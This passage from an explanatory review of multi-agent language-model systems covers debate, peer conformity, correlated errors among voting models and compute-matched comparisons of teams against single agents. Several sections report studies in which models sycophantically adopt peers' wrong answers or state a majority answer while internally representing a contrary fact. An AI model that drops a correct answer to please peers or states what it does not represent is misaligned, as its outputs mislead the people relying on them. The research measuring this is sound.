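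Models were also swayed by the reasons a peer gave, including bad ones. In another test, Hao and colleagues had a single peer propose a wrong answer in 500 cases, selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead, with rates of 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, and the generic text, if anything, made it less likely to adopt the answer. Message length alone may have had some effect. Still, both models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a specific argument, so a change of position in response to an argument doesn't show that the argument was good.

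### Ten copies of a small model

Agents conform when they adopt an answer because their peers hold it, regardless of how good the reasons are. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with whoever one is talking to at the expense of the truth. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) looked for both in teams of ten copies of a small model. Each agent gave an answer and revised it twice before the team voted.

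In the debates, each agent read the answers and reasons of all nine others. In the self-correction condition, agents saw only their own previous answer before revising it. In a third condition, they saw peers' reasons from unrelated problems, which served a similar purpose to Qian's filler. The questions were school maths problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard).

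| Model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Self-correction | Tokens per problem: debate | Tokens per problem: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| **MMLU-Hard** | | | | | | |
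| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate did worse than self-correction in all six comparisons, though Llama's two differences could be chance. It also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to read output from nine others. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading solutions to other problems than after reading solutions to the problem at hand, though the solutions to other problems may have contained useful arithmetic. The debaters were at a disadvantage because the program passed on at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which could cut off a crucial step.

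Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the losses with three measures. They describe the first, modal sycophancy, as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for its peers' most common answer. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. In the appendices, however, they count every agent whose answer matches the majority's, even if the agent never changed its answer. An agent that was right from the start and agrees with a correct majority therefore counts as sycophantic. The main figures probably have the same problem. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a rate of 95.4% in a smaller test, although none of its agents lost a correct answer in the final round of debate.

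The vulnerability rate is the probability that an agent with a right answer in one round has a wrong one in the next. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard it was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% in self-correction, so the peers made little difference. For Ministral it was 70.0%. In 100 cases, Ministral's isolated agents succeeded and its debaters failed, and in 56 of these most of the debaters had been right in the first round. Agreement within the teams was lower in debate than in self-correction, so this wasn't ordinary conformity. The extra text seems to have caused the errors.

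The third measure, the oracle gap, is meant to capture correct answers that lose the vote. It is the share of problems on which at least one agent is right, minus the share the team gets right. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Ministral's debaters was right on 53.0% of the problems and the team on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. But the gap can also be large because the agents gave many different answers. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's gap was 24.3 points in debate and 41.7 in self-correction, where agents had no peers to conform to.

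Comparing agreement with accuracy gives better evidence of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the debating teams were right less often.

### Why one study found stubbornness and the other conformity

These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose ten agents are planning the van's route, and eight choose Station Road while two choose the ring road. If one of the two switches to Station Road after a debate, nine of the ten agents have kept their answer, which is stubbornness on Qian's measure, and nine hold the majority's answer, which is conformity on Bertalanič and Fortuna's measure.

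Bertalanič and Fortuna tested debate with Qwen3-8B-think, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its agents changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers per round, but 93.8% to 97.4% of the agents held the majority answer. Debate raised the model's accuracy on MMLU-Hard to 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction, though the test used only 100 questions.

The studies also used different models. Qian's were released in 2026 and reasoned before each turn, while Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used small models that wrote a few lines. Members of Qian's debates answered one message at a time, but each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents faced nine peers at once. An agent may also change its answer because a peer shows that a sum is wrong, a kind of reason it would rarely have on a question of opinion.

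Seeing its own earlier answer may also make an agent less likely to change it. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B's probability of choosing the option it held was 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once its own answer was in the context. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested this more directly by hiding the earlier answer. They had models complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" and then had three scripted peers insist on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't. With their first answers visible, the other three models gave in at rates from 25% for Gemma-4-E4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

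Ni and Zou also examined the hidden states of the models that gave in. To get from the Sagrada Familia to Madrid, a model has to use the fact that the church is in Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. They translated the hidden states into the words the model was inclined to produce, and checked whether "Spain" appeared among the top 100 more often than an unrelated country. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma. In Llama it was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when they hid the earlier answer.

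The agents were therefore stating the majority's answer while still representing a fact that pointed to their original one. A unanimous vote can thus overstate how far the agents have been persuaded. This doesn't prove that they privately believed their original answer, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question and still say "Rome".

### Protecting a correct minority

Telling agents to think for themselves also makes them resist peers who are right. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

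According to earlier work reviewed in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), one correct dissenter can sharply reduce how often other agents give in. The dissenter still loses a majority vote if the others don't change their answers, so in *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify when the minority answer should win. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

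Always siding with the lone agent would greatly reduce accuracy, because it is usually wrong. He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, which isn't a language model, on features of the debate. These included who changed position, how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept introducing new arguments, and GPT-4o's grades of the reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 rightly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points out of a possible 10. When GPT-4o judged the debates itself, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

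The gain is small and probably somewhat inflated. He and colleagues set the classifier's confidence threshold for overturning a vote separately for each of the six benchmarks, using the same questions on which they report the result. The best single threshold for all six gave a gain of 1.08 points. More than a third of the net gain came from the school maths problems in GSM8K, where all 11 reversals were right. A lone agent that has found an arithmetic mistake may be easier to recognise than one with better common sense.

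### Letting agents interrupt

Another remedy is meant to stop errors before they spread. In most debates, an agent delivers its whole message before anyone can object, so the other agents receive a false premise along with everything built on it. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) reveal each message one sentence at a time and let other agents interrupt when they have something urgent to say.

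Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* reports results from the same group on 1,000 questions from MMLU. The agents had different personalities, and each calculated an urgency score that rose when it detected an error and stayed low when it had nothing to add. When one agent began with a wrong answer, accuracy was 68.7% with a fixed speaking order, 73.8% with a flexible order and 79.2% with interruptions. When two began with wrong answers, the figures were 37.2%, 43.7% and 49.5%. The flexible order accounted for about half of the total improvement in both cases.

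These comparisons are between kinds of discussion and don't include a majority vote on the agents' first answers. If a group has at least three agents and only one begins wrong, that vote is always right. Even the best discussion, at 79.2%, would then have turned a correct majority into a wrong final answer on about a fifth of the questions, and interruption would be reducing the errors that discussion introduces. In groups of three where two agents begin with the same wrong answer, the vote is always wrong, so the 49.5% would be an improvement over voting.

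Agents also need to know when to interrupt. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) includes a guessing game in which one model describes something and Llama 3 8B tries to guess it. Without interruptions, the pair succeeded 74.3% of the time. Prompting the listener to interrupt cut this to 50.0% and increased the amount of communication by a third. A listener trained to decide when to interrupt kept the success rate at 74.3% and reduced communication by about a quarter. Asking the speaker to be concise worked almost as well, with 75.3% success and a fifth less communication.

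## Whether the systems' errors are independent

Suppose A and B both report that Mill Bridge is open. If both read the same out-of-date website, B's report adds little, because any error there would mislead both. Majority votes have the same weakness. In the earlier example, voting raised five agents' accuracy from 60% to about 68% only because they made their mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy would stay at 60%.

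### What independence means

Two agents' errors are independent if one agent being wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. If each agent is wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions (20% × 20%). If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, both are wrong on 20%.

Errors can be correlated even if the agents never exchange a message, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each agent is never wrong on the easy half of the questions and is wrong 40% of the time on the hard half, for an overall error rate of 20%. Even if two agents err independently on each hard question, both are wrong on 16% of the hard questions, or 8% of the whole set, which is twice the 4% above. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this to one system that writes code and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw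 gets through is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same code is hard for both. Independence therefore depends on both systems and the set of tasks, so a description of either system alone can't establish it.

Using models from different makers doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since companies train on overlapping public text. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had five coding tools, running 23 models, write the same missile-defence program in three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed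 on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle passing through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Human programmers had shown the same pattern of shared failures in a 1986 experiment with this specification.

Giving copies of one model different personas or instructions changes even less about where their errors come from. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), telling some voters to try small cases first and others to work backwards didn't improve voting on competition mathematics. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than varied answers. If a depot handles 1,000 parcels and three agents guess 100, 200 and 300, their guesses differ but any average of them is far too low. For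 the same reason, picking varied starting answers for a debate, as Zhu and colleagues did, doesn't make the agents' errors independent.

### The limit on what more agents can do

Suppose N agents estimate a number. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

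σ²/N + ρσ²(N − 1)/N = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

| Correlation ρ | 5 agents | 30 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.03σ² | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68σ² | 0.61σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.90σ² | 0.90σ² |

Adding agents shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/N, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones when the correlation ρ is 0.6, and to about 1.1 when it is 0.9.

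Voting also has a minimum error rate that adding more voters cannot lower. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for questions with two possible answers, using a model in which each voter's result depends partly on a random factor shared by all voters. If every voter is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.6, a vote among an unlimited number of voters still gets 14% of questions wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, it gets 19% wrong, barely better than a single voter's 20%.

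*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can still work despite a good deal of correlation between errors when there are many possible answers. If 40% of a model's attempts at a sum are right and the rest are spread over dozens of different wrong numbers, the right answer still wins a large vote.

### Thirty estimates from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič, who also ran the debates between ten copies of a small model, measured these correlations directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They put 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. These questions ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Teams of up to 30 copies of a model answered before any communication. The researchers measured errors in powers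 of ten, so an answer of 10,000 when the truth is 1,000,000 has an error of −2. They averaged each team's answers on the same scale.

If three copies answer 8,000, 10,000 and 12,500 to that question, averaging removes the small differences between them and leaves the error of −2. Most of the errors were shared in this way. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two copies of one model and 0.591 between two different models, close to the values in the table. Using a team of thirty instead of a single agent reduced the error by a median of 1.7% across the models, and by 5.4% at best. If the copies' errors had been able to cancel out on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

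After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between copies on the same team. As in the example of easy and hard questions above, the copies erred almost independently on any one question, but their errors were correlated across the whole set. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this accounted for only about 17% of the shared error. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves. Removing the doubtful questions barely changed the result, so mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shared error.

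Changing how much the copies disagreed had little effect on their error. Three rounds of debate among five copies reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but barely changed the error they shared. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, more than quadrupled the spread in four models but changed the team's error by at most about 1%.

These were mostly small models with their thinking modes turned off, so the figures may not hold for models that reason at length. Averaging also helps more when a model's answers to a question vary widely. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, teams made up only of gpt-oss-20b instances cut the error by 21.7%.

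### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had answers from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

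Having the same developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. In the paper's regression, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often on Helm than two average models do, and 5 points more often on HuggingFace. So on Helm, two strong models from rival companies may well share more of their errors than two average ones from the same company. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no relationship between them.

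These numbers describe which wrong answers the models choose, not how often they are wrong together, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. Random choice is also a low baseline. Exam writers include wrong options that tempt people who half know the subject, so unrelated human candidates would also agree more often than chance predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy. Two models that give the true answer to a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the best models' errors because those models make few real ones.

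### Copies that misread a teammate together

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder for a second copy to catch. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions. Under the first, a colour hint meant "play the newest card it touches" and a number hint meant "keep these cards". The second reversed these meanings. Models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player used. Three copies of a model observed each player, so that one could make up for another's misreading.

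For players who had received a hint, and whose behaviour therefore gave some evidence, the results were:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

Opus made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but the chance that all three copies failed together was still more than half as high. Much of this overlap comes from the difficulty of the games, since an ambiguous game misleads any reader. But three copies of Opus failed together 1.66 times as often as expected from difficulty and accuracy alone, an excess that GPT-5.4-mini didn't show. Giving Opus 13 times as many thinking tokens didn't change its accuracy on these players or the benefit of using three copies.

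People's errors are also correlated. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three forecasters from the most accurate tenth of a forecasting tournament were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 0.15%.

A team of different Claude models was less accurate per observer than the Opus copies (83% against 88%), but its three observers all misread the same player less often (7.5% against 9.0%). So the less accurate team can be safer when one correct observer is enough. When every agent has to be right, errors do less harm if they coincide. Suppose a delivery succeeds only if A is right about the roads and B is right about the opening hours, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The delivery fails 36% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% if they always coincide.

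### When mixing models pays

Mixing model families can help considerably. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixed team of eight beat eight copies of the best single model by up to 14 percentage points on formal logic. On the Fermi questions, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the same models had in teams of their own copies. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

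The variance formula shows why. Averaging five copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.92σ², while averaging five different models with a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.68σ². The mixture is therefore more accurate only if its members' own variance is less than about 1.35 times that of the best model, which means their typical errors can be no more than about 16% larger. The five similar models had errors roughly 30% to 40% larger than those of the best model's team, so their lower correlation didn't make up for this.

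Even when errors are fully independent, weak members can make a majority vote less accurate than the best model alone. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper attributes this to correlated errors and concludes that voting doesn't help. The errors were correlated, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the vote also gave Gemini no more weight than a model that scored 57.7%. The vote still scored almost ten points above the models' average of about 74.6%, so it would have been useful to someone who didn't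 know which model was best.

At least one of the 15 systems was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so the result doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group collectively knows the answers.

Measuring how much models' errors overlap can help a little in choosing a team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selected teams of three from 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Teams chosen by accuracy alone scored 74.72% over seven benchmarks, and teams chosen by also considering how much the models' errors and answer preferences overlapped scored 75.52%. The method of combining answers can matter more. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a diverse team did much better than a uniform one when a judge picked the final answer, but no better under a majority vote. A judge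 can choose an answer that only one member gave, but if the judge is poor enough, diversity makes the team worse.

Mixing models can also make coordination worse when agents have to act together. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams playing a game with assigned roles scored an average of 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves, though most of the mixed teams scored higher on the game's basic tasks.

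### What agreement is worth

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta the same search results and asked whether 1,189 predicted events had happened. DeepSeek's model was right 82.4% of the time and Meta's 81.2%. If their errors had been independent, an answer on which both agreed would have been right about 95% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too in 77% of cases. These figures imply that their shared answers were right only about 85% of the time, so agreement from Meta's model raised the chance that DeepSeek's answer was right by less than three percentage points.

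Some of these shared errors came from the search results. One question was whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. The models received ten sources about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three wrongly answered no.

Agreement between the models was still some indication that an answer was right. Unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for split votes, so disagreement was a good reason to ask a person. When the three models agreed and were also highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time, though Kota could establish this only because the outcomes were known.

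When the correct answers are unknown, agreement between models can be mistaken for accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other and 0.52 to 0.60 with labels that two human experts had settled on. The models tended to diagnose a misunderstanding of the mathematics too often. The human labels are an imperfect standard, since the experts had scored only 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences. All three models also used the same instructions and examples, which may have led them to make the same mistakes.

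Testing both systems on tasks with known answers can show whether their errors are independent. If they are, the rate at which both fail should be close to the product of their separate failure rates. Ghanem proposes a ratio based on this comparison for systems that write and check code. The ratio is about 4 for the DeepSeek and Meta models, where independence would give 1. A program that runs the code can also help, because it doesn't share a language model's typical errors. But it will pass code that correctly implements a mistaken specification, and writing that specification in two formal languages won't expose the mistake if both versions contain it.

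## One system or several with the same computing budget

A team of agents usually does more computing than a single agent, and that alone can make it more accurate. Suppose five agents plan a van's route and then revise their plans twice. They write 15 replies, while a single agent would write one, and they also read each other's replies. If the team finds a better route, the discussion may have helped, but one agent might have found the same route with 15 attempts or more time to think. In 2025, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

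### What to hold fixed

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison can match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, running time, the number of independent attempts, and tool use, such as running code. Matching one often leaves another unequal. For example, agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent but use many more tokens. "The same budget" therefore means little unless researchers say which resource they are matching, preferably before they see the results.

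Discussion uses up tokens quickly. If K agents answer in T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, they call the model KT times. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the K − 1 replies that the others have just written. Let r be the share of tokens in one ordinary attempt that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. The debate then costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

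separate attempts. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 15 + 20 = 35, so a vote that used the same number of tokens would have 35 voters instead of five.

An unequal comparison can still be informative, depending on which side uses more compute. If a single agent does as well as a team while using no more compute, discussion gave the team no advantage over that agent. The votes that Choi and colleagues compared with debate also used no more compute than the debate, because they counted only the debaters' first answers. To show that discussion helped, a team has to beat an alternative that used at least as much compute.

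Many published successes of agent teams disappear when the team is compared with a stronger baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined the tables of nine studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent and the study also reported a score for repeated attempts without discussion. The team's lead disappeared against the repeated attempts in 53 of these cases, though only 15 of those 53 leads had been clearly larger than chance variation to begin with. The nine studies aren't a fair sample of the field, since six of them are sceptical audits.

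*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with 23 small models. Three agents that debated for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no detectable advantage over a vote among nine independent answers.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect voting to do at least as well as debate on the same token budget. If each agent has 1,000 tokens and reads four messages of 150 tokens, it has 400 left for its own reasoning, while a voter that reads no messages keeps all 1,000. As long as accuracy rises with the amount of reasoning, debate can do better only if the messages contain something that the agent could not have reached by thinking longer.

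### The argument from information

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use information theory to consider whether a message between agents can contain anything new. They argue that one agent should do at least as well as a team with the same thinking-token budget.

Their argument relies on mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose exactly one of four roads is open, and each is equally likely. Finding out which takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is two bits. A notice that rules out two of the roads reduces the uncertainty to one bit, so the notice and the open road have one bit of mutual information.

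Tran and Kiela start from two premises. A single agent sees the whole context, C, which includes the question and any earlier reasoning. The team computes its messages, M, from C, possibly with some random choices that have no connection to the correct answer, Y. Anyone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M. Write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between Y and X, and I(Y; X | Z) for what X adds for someone who already has Z. Then

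I(Y; C) = I(Y; C and M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) ≥ I(Y; M).

The first equality holds because M adds no information about the answer beyond what C provides. The second splits the total into the information M provides and whatever C adds to it, which can't be negative. Processing can therefore lose information about the answer but can't create any, a result known as the data processing inequality.

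For example, suppose A reads the notice that rules out two roads and writes "Take Station Road" to B. The message sounds more definite than the notice, but A guessed between the two remaining roads, so B still has only an even chance of being sent the right way.

Tran and Kiela then argue that the best method of answering from C makes no more errors than the best method of answering from M. An agent with C can produce the same messages and apply to them any method that uses M, so it can match that method's error rate.

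### What the argument leaves open

This conclusion applies to the best possible reader of C, and no real model reads that well. The question "Is 8,633 prime?" determines its own answer, so a message pointing out that 8,633 = 89 × 97 adds no information in the mathematical sense. The message would still help almost any reader, because information can be present in a context without the model having extracted it.

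A single agent could also find those factors in its own thinking, so the example doesn't favour teams. But the inequality doesn't include the computing budget, so we can't use it to determine which arrangement would find them more often with the same number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, and accepts that it doesn't show whether debate or voting works better with the same amount of computation.

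The inequality also compares C with M alone. But in many teams, the agent that gives the final answer sees the original question as well as the messages, so it has both C and M. By the first equality above, an ideal reader would do as well with C alone as with both.

Real models often overlook facts in a long context or get distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing C with a damaged version. Neither the damaged version nor M can hold more information than C, but either may hold more than the other. If one agent reads a hundred pages badly, five agents that each read twenty pages and report the important facts may well provide a better basis for an answer.

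Finally, the premises don't hold if no agent has all of C, as when A has the council's notice and B has the customer list. They also fail if a tool supplies new evidence, or if the agents are different models and one recalls a fact another never learned. In these cases, a message can contain information its receiver lacked.

### Testing one agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film, where that person was born and who founded the town. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, and the prompts contained no documents, so the models had to recall the facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The budget was a cap on thinking tokens, excluding prompts and final answers.

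A single agent could use the whole budget on one line of reasoning. The teams divided it in five ways:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, workers take them in turn and pass on their results, and another agent gives the answer.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
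- **Debate:** two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer and offers a better one, and a judge chooses.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately and a judge chooses.

These are the average scores over the four models and two question sets:

| Thinking-token cap | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
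| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. The teams also didn't always stay within the cap. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.9% in debate, with 317 reported thinking tokens, and 36.8% alone, with 84. Without this model, debate's average lead at 100 tokens falls from 8 points to about 4. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the best average, though its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000.

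The single agent also used far fewer tokens at the higher caps. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Qwen scored 26.3% on FRAMES when working alone, using an average of 1,307 tokens, compared with 24.0% and 4,061 tokens in debate. Since the single agent did at least as well with fewer tokens, this is good evidence that Qwen gained nothing from this form of debate.

The averages combine models with different results. At 10,000 tokens, debate did worse than one agent with both open models and better with both Gemini models, on both question sets. The thinking budget is only a guide for Gemini, and a single Gemini agent usually stopped thinking long before reaching it. Tran and Kiela therefore also tested a single agent told to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. On MuSiQue, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.8% to 36.9%, above debate's 35.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's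 score rose from 42.8% to 43.6%, still below debate's 45.8%. Extra thinking may explain some, but perhaps not all, of debate's advantage with Gemini.

The debate was also limited because the agents never saw each other's reasons. The instructions told them to reason in private and output only their final answers. The experiment therefore can't show how exchanging reasons affects performance when computing budgets are equal.

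Tran and Kiela examined the sequential team's errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's thinking but not in its final answer, which is the kind of loss the information argument predicts. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared in the team's thinking. The team tended to consider more people and places than the single agent and to drift away from the question.

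### Damaging the context

Tran and Kiela tested whether a damaged context favours teams by corrupting Qwen's thinking text before the model wrote its answer. With a cap of 1,000 tokens and no corruption, one agent got 26.0% of the MuSiQue questions right and the sequential team got 22.9%. When 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, the scores were 24.3% and 21.7%. At 50% they were 23.1% and 22.3%, and at 70% the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%.

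Masking 70% of the words also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting 70% of them didn't, and neither did adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The team's score stayed between 21.5% and 23.3% whatever the damage. The team may have depended less on its thinking text, since each worker also saw the original question and the results of earlier steps. Because the program damaged the model's own notes and not a long document, the experiment provides little evidence about how either arrangement copes with long inputs.

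### Mixture-of-agents

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion about teams. They compared two methods, debate and mixture-of-agents, with a vote among repeated answers.

In mixture-of-agents, several agents called proposers answer separately. In the next layer, each proposer reads all the answers and writes a new one that combines them. This can repeat for several layers, until a final agent, the aggregator, writes a single answer. Proposers see only the previous layer's answers, so the amount they read doesn't keep growing as it does in many debates. Five proposers and four layers produce 16 replies, five in each of the first three layers and one in the last.

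On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a single answer from Llama 3.1 70B was right 64.3% of the time. A vote among ten answers scored 68.7%, a debate among four agents 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents with five proposers and four layers 71.4%. With a comparable computing budget, debate beat the vote by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's lead could easily be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents' lead is more convincing, partly because Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on another benchmark and with a smaller model. But they tried many combinations of agents and rounds on the same questions and reported the best result for each method, which favours methods with more settings to vary.

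### Why the two studies disagree

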